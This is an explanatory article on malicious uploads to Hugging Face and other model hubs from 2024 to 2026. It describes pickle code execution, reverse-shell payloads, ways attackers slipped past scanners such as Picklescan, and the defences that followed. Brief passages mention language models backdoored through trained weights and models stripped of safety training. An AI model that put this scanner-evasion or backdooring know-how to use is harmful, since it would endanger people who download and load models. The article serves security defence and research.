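# Malicious models found on Hugging Face and other public model hubs

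## How loading a downloaded model can run someone else's code

A model hub is a public website where people upload trained machine-learning models for anyone to download. The largest is the Hugging Face Hub; others include ModelScope and Ollama. Since 2024, security researchers have repeatedly found uploads on these sites that run an attacker's code on the computer of anyone who loads them. The earliest of these attacks relied on a documented feature, rather than a bug, in the format that Python, the main programming language of machine learning, uses to save objects to disk.

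### The Hub and who runs it

Each model on the Hub has its own repository, a folder of files with a recorded history of changes. The weights, the millions or billions of numbers produced by training, take up most of the space. A configuration file describes the shape of the network so that a program knows where each number goes. Some repositories also hold Python files, usually because the standard libraries do not yet include the model's design. The model card is a page where the uploader describes the model and how to use it.

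Most users give the repository's name to a library such as Hugging Face's transformers, which downloads these files and loads the model in a single call. Downloading only copies the files, so the danger starts at loading, when a program reads the weights file and rebuilds the model from it.

More than 18 million people use Hugging Face to share more than 3 million models, according to the chip maker Nvidia, which has agreed to buy the company for about $12.9 billion and promises to keep the platform open. On 4 December 2026, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported that the purchase still needed regulatory clearance and was expected to close in the first half of 2027. Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) had given the same target in September. Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters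 reports* (2026) relayed news that the US Justice Department was asking whether the deal would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI. For now Hugging Face remains a separate company under its chief executive, Clément Delangue, and decides what to scan, label and delete.

### What counts as a malicious model

A malicious model is a model repository built to run an attacker's code, or to get it run, on the machine of whoever uses it. The definition includes purpose because the presence of code is weak evidence that a model is malicious. Hugging Face's documentation page *Third-party scanner* notes that code inside model weights "is not always malicious". The security company ReversingLabs agrees, but advises developers to document any custom loading steps and keep them out of the weights file. *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*,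 a 2024 post by the security company JFrog, reserves the term for uploads with a real, harmful payload (the code the attacker wants to run). This excludes proofs of concept, which are harmless versions of an attack made to show that it works, even when they use the same mechanism.

Malicious code in a model file is a different problem from weights trained to misbehave. For example, someone can train a coding model to write insecure programs whenever a certain phrase appears in the request. Loading that model runs no unwanted code, and searching the file for suspicious function calls will not reveal the behavior, because it is in the weights. The two problems can overlap. The security firm Trail of Bits has described an attack called Sleepy Pickle, in which code hidden in a model file tampers with the model as it loads.

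The term also excludes models stripped of their safety training. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that in July 2026 the Hub held more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", which indicate that they no longer refuse harmful requests. Such a model may help its user attack somebody else, but it does nothing to the user's own computer. Hugging Face's content policy forbids models designed to gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In early October the company took down one that its maker advertised for offensive hacking, but others with similar descriptions stayed up.

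Criminals can also use the Hub as free storage. For example, malware that reaches a victim by email can download its next component from a Hub repository, as it could from any other file host. This doesn't require the victim to load a model or know about Hugging Face.

### Pickle, one instruction at a time

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and PyTorch, a leading neural network library, uses it by default for model weights. The manual page for Python's *pickle* module has this warning near the top: "The pickle module is not secure. Only unpickle data you trust."

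Loading a pickle file can run code because the file is itself a small program. It consists of opcodes, instructions that Python carries out in order as it reads the file. They pass values to one another through a stack, where one instruction puts a value for a later one to use. Hugging Face's guide to the danger, *Pickle Scanning*, begins with a file that holds one sentence of text and uses five opcodes. PROTO gives the version of the format, and FRAME gives the length of what follows. SHORT_BINUNICODE puts the sentence on the stack, and MEMOIZE saves a reference to it so that later instructions can reuse it. STOP ends the program, and the item on top of the stack becomes the result.

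That file is harmless, but many Python objects are more complicated than a sentence and can only be rebuilt by calling functions, so the format has opcodes for that too. GLOBAL names a module and a function inside it, and Python imports the module and puts the function on the stack. STACK_GLOBAL does the same with names that are already on the stack. REDUCE takes a function and its arguments off the stack, calls the function, and puts the result on the stack. By default, Python will import any function the file names.

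The guide goes on to put a few extra instructions in front of a similar sentence, using fickling, a tool from Trail of Bits for inspecting and editing pickles. The addition is harmless and prints one line on the screen. When the user's program opens the altered file and asks Python to load it, this is what happens:

| Opcode | What Python does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL | Fetches `exec`, a built-in function that runs any text as Python code | `exec` |
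| MARK | Notes where the arguments begin | `exec`, marker |
| UNICODE | Adds a text: one line of Python that prints a message | `exec`, marker, text |
| TUPLE | Bundles everything above the marker into a set of arguments | `exec`, arguments |
| REDUCE | Calls `exec` with those arguments, and the message appears on the screen | an empty result |
| PROTO, FRAME | Reads the version and length of the original data | an empty result |
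| SHORT_BINUNICODE, MEMOIZE | Adds the original sentence and keeps a note of it | an empty result, the sentence |
| STOP | Ends the stream and returns the top item | the program receives the sentence |

The message appears before the program has received anything. The program then gets the sentence it expected, with no error. A model file altered in this way can load and work normally after the attacker's code has run, so users can't tell whether a download is safe by checking that it works.

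Attackers use `exec` because pickle stores a function's name but not its code, so they cannot put a function of their own in the file. They can, however, include code as text, which `exec` then runs.

Attackers can use a Python method called `__reduce__` to avoid assembling opcodes by hand. When Python pickles an object, it can call this method to find out how to rebuild the object later. `__reduce__` usually returns a function and its arguments, and Python writes the function's name and the arguments into the file, followed by the REDUCE instruction. A legitimate class might return a function that recreates a table from its rows. An attacker's class returns a function that runs system commands, together with a command. The method itself runs on the attacker's machine when the file is saved, and the file stores its result rather than its code. The victim's computer can load the file without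 the attacker's class because it needs only the named function, and Python comes with standard functions for running code and commands.

PyTorch inherited pickle's risks because its model files are, according to ReversingLabs, basically compressed pickles, normally inside a ZIP archive. PyTorch's loading function, `torch.load`, opens the archive and rebuilds the objects by executing the pickle's opcodes. Until PyTorch adopted a safer default in 2025, `torch.load` did not restrict which functions the file could call unless the user changed the settings. Users of the transformers library often ran `torch.load` indirectly, because the library called it for them.

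Python's advice to load only trusted data works for researchers reopening their own files, but it works poorly on a public hub, where people go to use files from strangers. In its guide, Hugging Face's first piece of advice is "don't use pickle", but the company acknowledges that the format is too widespread to disappear soon.

### Routes that do not need pickle

Keras, another library for neural networks, lets a developer include a Lambda layer, which runs an arbitrary Python function as a step in the network. A saved Keras model can contain that function, and whoever loads the model may run it. JFrog ranked Keras models as the second most common type on the Hub. It also found that transformers blocked this route because it loaded only the models' weights and left out the layers. Someone who loaded the same file with Keras's own functions had no such protection. This explains why Hugging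 Face's guide could recommend TensorFlow weights, the family that includes these Keras files, as a safe alternative to pickle. The advice holds only for weights loaded through transformers, not for complete models.

An uploader can also run code more directly, through Python files in the repository. Transformers contains the code for many common model designs, but a new design may need its own code, which the uploader can supply alongside the weights. The library runs this code only if the user turns on a setting named `trust_remote_code`. It then downloads the uploader's Python files and runs them with the same access to the computer as the user's own program. The setting's name warns of the risk, but an uploader can use the model card to tell users that they must turn it on, and a model with a truly new design does require it. Users who turn it on have to read the code or trust the uploader.

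### Hugging Face's protections at the start of 2024

By early 2024, Hugging Face's defences included three kinds of scan on the files in each repository. The malware scan used ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program that, according to the company, caught many dangerous files but did not cover pickle attacks. The secrets scan looked for passwords and access keys that uploaders had left in their files by mistake, so it mainly protected the uploader. Only the pickle scan addressed the attack described above.

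Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* says that the site warns visitors when a scan has found at least one unsafe file, and that a file with no badge may still be waiting for its scan or may have caused an error. JFrog pointed out that Hugging Face marked suspicious pickle models as "unsafe" but left them available for download. The label appeared on the website, so a programmer who loads a model by name from a script, without visiting its page, may never see it. According to Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), people who download models from public sources have "little to no protection" against malicious files.

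One reason to leave the files up was that legitimate models also call functions from their pickle files, so a scanner that blocked every doubtful file would have blocked some legitimate ones. Hugging Face advised users to rely on people and organisations they trusted, and offered signed uploads to help them do so. A signature shows who changed the repository but, as the Hugging Face guide notes, doesn't show that the file is safe.

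Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face developed for weights, avoids this problem because its files contain nothing for a loader to execute. A safetensors file starts with a description of each block of numbers (its name, type, shape and position), and the rest of the file is the numbers. The format has no opcodes and no way to name a function. This protects only the safetensors file itself, so a repository with safetensors weights can still contain a pickle, or a Python file that runs when the user enables `trust_remote_code`. In early 2024, anyone could still upload weights in the old format.

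Protection for those older files depended entirely on the pickle scan. Hugging Face uses an open-source program called Picklescan, which reads the opcodes without running them. This is possible because Python includes tools that list the contents of a pickle as text. The scan collects the name of every function the file would import and compares the names with a list of dangerous ones, such as `exec` and `eval`. If a name matches, Hugging Face marks the file "unsafe".

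Such a list covers only the functions that somebody thought to add in advance. A pickle can import any function on the victim's computer, including those in PyTorch and every other installed package, and an attacker needs only one that leads indirectly to running code. The same function can also have two names. The altered file above uses the Python 2 module name for `exec`, which Python 3 translates automatically, so a list has to include both versions. JFrog's researchers made a test model that used `runpy`, a standard Python module that runs other Python code, and the Hub displayed no warning. Their result contradicts Hugging Face's guide, which argued that a malicious pickle always leaves a trace of the `eval` import.

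Python's manual describes the opposite approach, a loader that accepts only a short list of harmless functions. An attacker then gains nothing by finding a function that nobody had considered. However, an honest model with an unusual component also fails to load until someone approves that component, and a careless approval makes attacks possible again. Hugging Face's guide also proposed a list of approved imports for the Hub, but only as a possible future step. The guide warned that the existing scanner was "not 100% foolproof" and that users remained responsible for checking what they loaded.

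## 2024: JFrog's report of about 100 malicious models

In late February 2024, JFrog reported that it had found about 100 malicious models on the Hugging Face Hub. News sites soon repeated the number. Ars Technica's *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* (2024) added that only ten of the models were "truly malicious", according to an email from JFrog. Most of the others appeared to be harmless demonstrations by researchers or curious users.

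### How JFrog counted

JFrog had built a system that scanned new models on the Hub several times a day. It focused on PyTorch and TensorFlow Keras files because both are popular and people had already published ways to run code from them. According to *Detecting Malicious AI Models*, JFrog's documentation for the scanner, it first finds models that run code as they load, then checks whether that code is malicious.

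JFrog wrote that PyTorch models were the most common in its count, "followed closely" by Keras models, but Security Boulevard's *Security Vulnerabilities Popping Up on Hugging Face’s AI Platform* (2024) reported a split of about 95% to 5%. According to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, about half of the flagged models could hijack objects on the user's device, and about a fifth opened a reverse shell, a program that connects from the victim's machine to the attacker's and lets the attacker type commands. Firewalls often allow such connections because they start from inside the network.

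### baller423/goober2

JFrog's most detailed example was goober2, a PyTorch model from a new user named baller423. The model was no longer on the Hub when the report came out. The uploader had apparently used pickle's `__reduce__` method to put a short Python program in the model file, and JFrog's researchers extracted the program with fickling.

The program first checks the operating system. On Linux or a Mac, it connects to a fixed internet address, attaches its own input and output to that connection, and starts a command shell. It does this in a background thread, so the model can continue loading. On Windows, it keeps trying the address in the foreground until it connects, so the user would probably have seen the model hang. It then starts PowerShell, a Windows command program, with one thread to receive the attacker's commands and another to send back the results. On any of these systems,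 whoever controls the address can do anything the user's account can do, including copying access keys for an employer's systems.

The address belonged to KREONET, a high-speed network for South Korean universities and research institutes. JFrog took this as a possible sign that researchers had made the model.

### The star23 models and the decoy machine

Shortly after goober2 disappeared, JFrog found the same program in models from an account named star23, with a different address and port. JFrog thought the name of one model, baller13, suggested a link to baller423. The security company NSFOCUS found better evidence of a link, described in its *AI Supply Chain Security*, when it extracted four addresses from nine star23 models that were still online. One was the South Korean address from goober2, another belonged to a Sri Lankan academic network, and a German hosting company owned the other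 two.

Star23 warned people not to download some of its models. Hugging Face's change histories show that the account uploaded the model file for baller10 on 13 December 2023 and the next day gave baller12 a model card consisting only of the words "no download". The card for baller13, dated 13 January, reads "do not download". Star23 posted these warnings weeks before JFrog's report, so they were not an excuse invented after the publicity, but anyone who loaded the models from a script could easily have missed them.

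Users complained about baller8, another star23 model, and JFrog concluded that they "were victims of this model". The complaints are weak evidence of that. Hugging Face's discussion page for baller8 lists three threads by two people. Two are formal reports, and the third is an insult, apparently aimed at the uploader. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, reporting a repository opens a public discussion. A person could file such a report without loading the model, after inspecting the file or seeing a scanner's warning. None of the thread titles mentions a compromised computer.

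JFrog also tried to find out what the people behind the models wanted. It set up a decoy machine, or honeypot, on a server isolated from any sensitive network, stocked it with fake secrets and the software a data scientist would use, and recorded every command. The decoy connected to the attacker's server, but no commands arrived, and the connection closed after a day. It may have sat idle because a researcher only wanted to show that the shell opened, or because an attacker had spotted the decoy or wasn't watching.

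### Researchers or attackers?

JFrog's post is inconsistent about what the 100 models were. It first says that they all had "real, harmful payloads" and that false positives were excluded. Later, it says that most "malicious" payloads really come from researchers or bug bounty hunters (people rewarded for finding security flaws) trying to run code for seemingly legitimate purposes. One of its examples opens the calculator on a Mac. By JFrog's stricter definition, the headline number should have been about ten.

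JFrog did not list those ten in its post. The nine star23 models that NSFOCUS examined, plus goober2, would also make ten. If they are the same ten, a single person or group may have made every "truly malicious" model in the report, using one piece of code. This is only a guess from the matching count. If a fifth of about 100 models opened reverse shells, there were about 20, so JFrog must have judged some of them to be demonstrations.

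Several details suggest that star23 was a researcher. Two of the four addresses were on academic networks, the model cards warned people off, and the names were unlikely to attract anyone looking for a useful model. A security tester writing as 5stars217 (2024) said in *Practicalities of Malicious Models* that they recognised some of their own payloads in the news coverage. 5stars217 thought many of the "malicious" uploads on the Hub came from bounty hunters and from red teamers, who attack organisations to test their defences.

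5stars217 also argued that an attacker who has made a malicious model still has to get somebody to load it. The most effective method 5stars217 had found was to register an organisation on the Hub under a company's name. Some employees joined after receiving an official-looking invitation from Hugging Face's email system, while others found the organisation and asked to join. They then uploaded their own models, which 5stars217 could alter. 5stars217 expected real criminals to take over existing accounts and replace their models, as attackers had done with popular packages on npm, a site for sharing JavaScript code. Nobody has reported star23 trying anything like this.

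Some evidence points the other way. The program in star23's models was complete and worked on both Windows and Linux. NSFOCUS's records connected the two German addresses with earlier malicious activity, including a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) between 2017 and 2019. However, hosting companies rent the same address to successive customers, so that activity may have had nothing to do with star23. The academic addresses aren't conclusive either, because an attacker can break into a university's computer and work from there.

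JFrog argued that star23 had done wrong in either case, because security researchers should not publish working exploits and this code tried to reach a real address. *AI Model Security*, published the following month by Sonatype, another security company, raised similar doubts about death2, a star23 model that also opened a working reverse shell. JFrog's argument is sound, because anyone who loaded one of these models gave a stranger control of their computer, whatever the stranger's intentions. A researcher can show the danger without that risk. Sonatype described totally-harmless-model, which only opens its author's website, where there is a warning about what loading a model can do.

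Sonatype also found AvanModel, a demonstration by the security researcher Peng Ruikai. It makes the user's computer listen for incoming connections, rather than connect to an outside address, and gives a command shell to whoever connects. Its purpose was research, but it could expose a user to anyone able to reach the machine.

### A second count, by MalHug

Later in 2024, a team from Huazhong University of Science and Technology and the financial technology company Ant Group published a larger and better documented count. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) describes MalHug, a detection system that ran for more than three months on Ant Group's own copy of the Hub. It covered 705,991 models and 176,386 datasets, excluding models with restricted access.

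MalHug examines files without running them. For a PyTorch model, it unpacks the archive, lists the pickle's opcodes and looks for any that import or call functions. If it finds some, it uses fickling to turn the pickle into readable Python and extracts the suspicious part. For a Keras model, it recovers the code in any Lambda layers. It also reads dataset loading scripts, which are Python files that Hugging Face's software at the time ran by default when a user loaded the dataset.

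MalHug then uses taint analysis to follow data through the extracted code. Many legitimate programs read the computer's environment settings, and many send web requests, but a program that sends those settings to an outside server may be stealing secrets. MalHug also searches for known patterns, such as malicious shell commands, that taint analysis can miss. Finally, experienced researchers review the results by hand.

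Flagging models by a list of suspicious function names would have produced far more alarms. Hugging Face's scanner labels `getattr`, a Python function that fetches part of an object by name, as unsafe. Zhao and colleagues found 3,775 uses of it in models, but no malicious ones.

The team identified 91 malicious models, or about one in 7,800. Of these, 76 used pickle or a related format and 15 used Keras Lambda layers. Keras models made up a much larger share than in JFrog's count. The team also found nine malicious dataset scripts. The uploads dated from March 2022 to June 2024.

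Some of the 91 are proofs of concept rather than attacks such as remote control or theft of sensitive information, so the figure is more comparable to JFrog's 100 than to its ten. Star23 made ten of the 91. The paper's worked example of pickle analysis, gpt2-elite, comes from MustEr, an account that JFrog's researchers used for a test upload. The total is also uncertain, because the abstract of *Models Are Codes* on the conference website gives 264 malicious models for the same three-month deployment. The team had no reliable set of known malicious models to test MalHug on, so its miss rate is unknown.

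The clearest case of theft in the study was in a dataset script rather than a model. The script, in the repository Besthpz/best, closed the Chrome browser, decrypted the user's saved passwords and cookies, and sent them to a remote server. Malware that steals credentials this way is called an infostealer. Another dataset script sent out the user's name, system details and a list of running programs. Its purpose is harder to judge, because researchers also make their code contact a server to prove that it ran. Hugging Face planned to run dataset scripts only if users turned on `trust_remote_code`.

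Sonatype described a Hugging Face repository from January 2023 that helped distribute an infostealer disguised as popular Windows programs such as the text editor Notepad++. The campaign used Google ads to look convincing. Hugging Face disabled the repository after users reported it.

### What Hugging Face removed, and what it flagged

Hugging Face handled the models in JFrog's report unevenly. Goober2 had been deleted before JFrog published the report, though JFrog did not say who deleted it. By then Hugging Face had blocked baller8 after users reported it, and its notice on the model's page reads "This model contains malicious code."

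Ars Technica reported that Hugging Face had since removed goober2 and the other models JFrog had flagged, but baller13, which JFrog had named in its post, remained. An account called mcpotato, which carried a Hugging Face staff label in December 2023, had reported baller13. About a year later, Hugging Face still listed the repository and the report was still open. The "do not download" file was also still readable months after the staff report, with no block notice. Mcpotato's report on another star23 model, death, was also still open after about a year.

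Ars Technica also wrote that Hugging Face had detected none of the flagged models, but NSFOCUS found that Hugging Face's pickle scan had flagged the nine remaining star23 models, which the company continued to offer for download. Sonatype also saw "unsafe" labels on AvanModel and totally-harmless-model. According to Ars Technica, goober2 got past the malware scanner, but the separate pickle scan may still have flagged it.

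Other uploads had no "unsafe" label. Peng moved the AvanModel payload from a pickle into an ordinary Python file, and the new repository was not labeled. JFrog's `runpy` test model, MustEr/m3e_biased, was not labeled either, although its payload was in a pickle. JFrog (2025) later announced that it had partnered with Hugging Face to expose malicious models.

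## 2025 to early 2026: nullifAI and the limits of pickle scanning

In January 2025, ReversingLabs reported that two repositories on the Hub, glockr1/ballr7 and one with a name made up of zeros, contained a reverse shell but had no "unsafe" label. The company called the technique nullifAI because it evaded the AI community's existing protections. Each repository held two malicious files. The pickles began with a program much like those of 2024.

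Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* inferred from ReversingLabs' screenshots that the models had gone unnoticed for more than eight months, which would mean they were online by about May 2024. The article also noted that "ballr7" resembles the names of models JFrog had found, such as baller13. The same person may have made them all, or someone may have borrowed the name from JFrog's widely reported post.

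The files had two unusual features that could hide them from a scanner, but only one would have been much use to an attacker.

### The 7z archive

The uploader had compressed the files with 7z instead of ZIP, PyTorch's usual format. ReversingLabs thought this was probably why Picklescan had not flagged them. The German technology news site heise online described a screenshot of the scan results in which Picklescan had apparently not recognised the file as a pickle. ClamAV and a scanner from the security company Protect AI had found no problem.

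The same packaging kept `torch.load` from opening the files. A victim would have had to unpack the archive and then load the pickle inside it, and ReversingLabs described nothing that would have led anyone to do so. The models also did not imitate a popular model or use a name that someone might type by mistake. ReversingLabs concluded that they looked "more like a proof-of-concept model for testing a novel attack method".

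That is probably right, although, as Help Net Security noted, the payload was a working reverse shell rather than a harmless demonstration.

### The broken pickle

ReversingLabs unpacked the archives and found that each pickle had an invalid instruction shortly after the malicious code. Reading a broken pickle like this fails only after the earlier instructions have run. ReversingLabs wanted to know whether security tools would still detect the dangerous functions in such a file.

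To find out, its researchers made a harmless pickle that created a small text file when loaded. Picklescan gave the expected warning about this valid version, and the text file appeared when the researchers loaded it. They then made a broken version by inserting a single byte just before the final STOP instruction. The byte was the opcode for a piece of text, which Python expects to be followed by the text's length and contents, but almost nothing followed it.

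Picklescan reported an error when it reached the extra opcode, and gave no warning about the dangerous function earlier in the file. Python also stopped with an error there, but it had already created the text file.

The results differed because Picklescan first checked that a pickle was valid, and looked for dangerous functions only if it was. Python executes each opcode as it reads it, without checking the whole file first, so an error near the end cannot undo what the earlier opcodes did. Someone who loaded such a model would get an error message instead of a model, and might well assume the download was damaged.

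Picklescan flagged the valid version of the test file, so its list of dangerous functions already covered the function used there. Adding more names to the list would not have fixed this weakness.

ReversingLabs reported the models to Hugging Face on 20 January 2025. Hugging Face removed them in less than 24 hours, a much faster response than the one to star23's models. It also changed Picklescan to identify threats in broken pickles. Version 0.0.20 added support for 7z files, according to the change log in Safety CLI's *Picklescan*, and piwheels' *picklescan* dates that version to 12 February.

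### Why Hugging Face did not ban pickle

Hugging Face had explained its policy on pickle before nullifAI, when it announced a partnership with the cloud security company Wiz. Wiz's researchers had used a pickle file to run their own code inside Hugging Face's systems, so the format endangered the company as well as its users. Hugging Face said it had fixed the problems they exploited.

Hugging Face saw three options: ban pickle files, do nothing, or allow them while reducing the risk. It chose the third "for now". Besides its warnings, scans and safetensors, this meant isolating the parts of its own systems that run models. The company argued that many uses of pickle were low-risk or only for testing, and that people preferred a format they knew. It also complained that large technology and security firms had contributed little to a solution. It did not rule out ending support for pickle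 later.

A ban on pickle models would have affected a large part of the Hub. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 44.9% of repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month still contained pickle models in March 2025. Repositories with only pickle models had more than 400 million downloads a month and included 29 of the 100 most downloaded models. Meta, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Intel together had more than 500 pickle-only models.

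Many other repositories offered the same model in both pickle and safetensors, often because their owners kept the old file for compatibility after converting the model. A ban on pickle would disrupt users of these repositories less, since they already have the safetensors version, but people can still load the pickle files until the owners delete them.

### Two more scanners and their counts

Hugging Face also began showing results from outside scanners next to its own. It added Protect AI's Guardian in October 2024 and JFrog's scanner in March 2025. The two companies disagreed about what a scanner should flag.

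According to Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned*, by 1 April 2025 Guardian had scanned 4.47 million versions of models in 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models. Guardian treats any ability to run arbitrary code as unsafe, whatever the code is for. Protect AI argues that inspecting the code is not enough because attackers can make harmful code look innocent.

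These figures count what Guardian flagged, not attacks. If each flagged model had its own repository, Guardian flagged about one repository in 27. MalHug, which counted only malicious models, had found about one in 7,800. The two projects covered different periods and file types, but most of the gap must come from the difference in what they counted.

JFrog thought scanners raised far too many alarms. It analysed every model on the Hub that pickle scanning had marked "unsafe" and judged more than 96% of the warnings to be false. Many came from `getattr`, which MalHug's researchers had also found to cause false alarms. One object-detection model, for example, used it to fetch an ordinary part of its own network. Scanners had also marked more than 28,000 models as "suspicious", often for having a Keras Lambda layer. One of these was a legitimate model with 3 million downloads a month. JFrog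 feared that users would learn to ignore the labels.

JFrog's scanner is designed to solve this by extracting a model's code and working out what it does. JFrog said the scanner caught threats that others had missed. Loading one model that the Hub showed as safe would fetch and load a second model containing the harmful code. In a press release, JFrog counted 25 "zero-day" malicious models, meaning that nobody had previously identified them.

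JFrog sells this scanner, and the 96% figure depends on its own judgment of which models are harmless. The figure is plausible given MalHug's results, but the 25 are harder to assess. JFrog's example of a malicious Keras model that other scanners had rated only "suspicious" came from MustEr, the account JFrog's researchers had used for tests. The model only opened the Windows calculator. Some of the 25 may be similar demonstrations.

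Later press coverage conflated these numbers. The Next Web's *The AI industry’s model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (8 May 2026) reported that the Hub contained "hundreds of malicious models" and named nullifAI as the attack technique, citing Protect AI's 51,700 flagged models and JFrog's 100. ReversingLabs had found only two nullifAI repositories, which Hugging Face had deleted more than 15 months earlier, but a reader could easily conclude that nullifAI was a new campaign involving hundreds of models. JFrog's 100 came from its 2024 report and were mostly harmless demonstrations. The article also described 7z compression as a way to defeat Picklescan, which had supported 7z files since February 2025.

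### PyTorch changes its default

Scanners try to recognise malicious files before anyone loads them. PyTorch can also limit what a file can do during loading, and version 2.6, released on 29 January 2025, made this the default (PyTorch, 2025). The developers had been warning users about the change since version 2.4, so it was not a response to nullifAI, although the release came nine days after ReversingLabs contacted Hugging Face.

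The new default turns on the `weights_only` setting of `torch.load`. The PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki explained in *BC-Breaking Change* that this setting replaces Python's usual pickle reader with one that accepts only a short list of approved classes and functions. Ordinary weights load as before. If the file references `exec`, loading fails before Python calls it, so breaking the pickle later in the stream doesn't help the attacker.

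Some legitimate files also fail to load. A developer who saved a complete model object, rather than only its weights, has to turn the setting off to load it. To load files with other kinds of object, such as arrays from the numerical library NumPy, the user has to approve the classes those files need.

Kellas and colleagues took the 1,500 most popular repositories that had only pickle models and used fickling to list the functions in each file without running it. Of the 1,426 repositories they could examine, 219 (15.4%) had at least one model that PyTorch's new default would reject. People had downloaded those 219 repositories 79.6 million times in a month.

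One was a model from Flair, a text-analysis library, that finds the names of people and places in English text. Flair's models use functions outside PyTorch's list, so the library turns the protection off, leaving its users dependent on scanners. Hugging Face's scanner marked some of the model's imports as suspicious. Kellas and colleagues had to review both the model and the library's source code to establish that the model was harmless, which few users would do for every download.

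The restricted reader has also had flaws. Averlon's *GHSA-ggpf-24jw-3fcw* reproduces a warning to users of vLLM, a program for running language models, that turning on `weights_only` did not fully protect them in PyTorch versions before 2.6. Another flaw, listed in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026), let a specially made file corrupt memory and possibly run code even with the setting on. PyTorch fixed it in version 2.10.

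### More holes in Picklescan

Picklescan's maintainers spent much of 2025 closing gaps that outside researchers had found. They had already added `runpy`, the module in JFrog's unlabeled test model, to the scanner's list of dangerous functions in May 2024. Between late January 2025 and early March 2026 they released 22 new versions, though not all fixed security problems.

Sonatype's *Bypassing picklescan* disclosed four flaws in the scanner, all fixed by version 0.0.23 in March 2025. One was another gap in the blocklist, which let a pickle install a malicious software package. The other three involved the archive that contains the pickle. Picklescan either overlooked a file inside the archive or failed to read an irregular archive that PyTorch would still load.

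In August 2025 the maintainers fixed another flaw in how Picklescan tracked function names. GitLab's *GHSA-9gvj-pp9x-gcfr* (2025) notes that the flaw also affected the scanner on Hugging Face's website, so an attacker could have used it against the Hub.

JFrog reported three more flaws to Picklescan's maintainers in June 2025. The maintainers fixed them in version 0.0.31 in September, and JFrog published the details in December in *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025). Two of the flaws again involved files that PyTorch could load but Picklescan failed on. The third caused Picklescan to rate a dangerous function only "suspicious". Neither JFrog nor Sonatype described an attack that had used any of their findings.

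Most of these flaws resemble the broken pickle. Picklescan can protect users only if it reads a file exactly as PyTorch does, and PyTorch accepts many old and irregular files so that people can keep using them. In *The Art of Hide and Seek*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) counted 22 ways that five popular libraries end up loading a pickle, and the scanners they tested missed 19 of them. JFrog recommended that organisations reject a model whenever a scan fails for any reason. That rule would have blocked ReversingLabs' broken test file, because Picklescan reported an error, but it would also block harmless models that a scanner cannot read.

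The list of dangerous functions also remained incomplete. The vulnerability-tracking site stack.watch describes a critical flaw in which a pickle could use a single function missing from the list to access every function on it. The maintainers fixed the flaw in version 1.0.4 in March 2026.

JFrog still defends this kind of list, as long as a research team keeps it up to date. The company argues that a strict list of approved functions slows developers down and encourages them to turn the protection off. Flair is an example of this.

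Kellas and colleagues propose a way to make approved lists less strict. Their program, PickleBall, analyses the source code of a library such as Flair, works out which functions its models need, and allows only those. They tested it on 252 harmless models and 84 malicious ones, some of which were synthetic. It blocked all the malicious models and loaded 79.8% of the harmless ones. Failing to load a fifth of legitimate models is a serious limitation for a tool meant to replace Python's own pickle reader. An attacker could also try to do harm using only the allowed functions.

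Hugging Face's other scanners also improved. ClamAV once did not cover pickle attacks, but Cisco, which develops it, says it can now detect malicious code in common model files.

### The fake Qwen2 model

In March 2026 a reverse shell in a pickle again reached the Hub without a warning. The evidence comes from one researcher's page, *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026). An account named NoSpaceAvailable uploaded the model on 27 March to an organisation called LQCTestingSpace. The model's configuration file described a 24-layer version of Qwen2, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The weights for such a model take up hundreds of megabytes, but the file that was supposed to hold them was only about 10 kilobytes. It contained only a short command that would connect the user's computer to a rented cloud server in Singapore.

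The researcher found the model on 30 March and reported it to Hugging Face, which removed it. By then it had been online for three days and had 108 downloads. Every scanner on its page showed either "No issue" or, for an unfinished scan, "Queued". The command was in plain text inside the file, so the researcher attributed the lack of detection to the packaging. The uploader had used TAR, an archive format that early versions of PyTorch used and that existing scanners could not read, according to the researcher. `torch.load` could open these files directly, unlike nullifAI's 7z archives.

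It is unclear how many people were at risk. The researcher did not say which PyTorch version the file would run on. The default in version 2.6 and later should have refused the command, which would leave only people who used older versions or had turned the protection off. The 108 downloads do not show how many people were affected, because downloading a model does not load it and automated programs also download files from the Hub. The researcher did not identify anyone whose computer had connected to the server.

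The uploader's purpose is also unknown. The account made 12 changes to the repository in two sessions on consecutive days, the last five within 11 minutes. The researcher took this as a sign that an attacker was refining the payload. But someone testing Hugging Face's scanners might have done the same, and the organisation's name included the word "Testing".

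## 2026: Campaigns that put the attack outside the pickle file

The fake Qwen2 model of March 2026 had its malicious code in a pickle, so a better pickle scanner could have caught it. From May, researchers reported campaigns where attackers put their code elsewhere. Some used a script the user had to run or the Python files that come with a model. Others used GGUF, a single-file format for programs that run language models locally. Several of these attackers were after money, a motive nobody had shown for the people behind star23 or nullifAI.

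### May: the copy of an OpenAI release

On 7 May the security company HiddenLayer found malicious code in Open-OSS/privacy-filter, one of the top trending repositories on the Hub. According to its report *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the uploader imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter and copied its model card almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's PDF. The main difference was that the fake card told users to copy the repository to their computer and run a file from it, `start.bat` on Windows or `loader.py` on Linux and Mac.

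Anyone who followed these instructions ran the attacker's program themselves. Safetensors weights, PyTorch's restricted reader and leaving `trust_remote_code` off would not have protected them, because the attack did not depend on loading a model.

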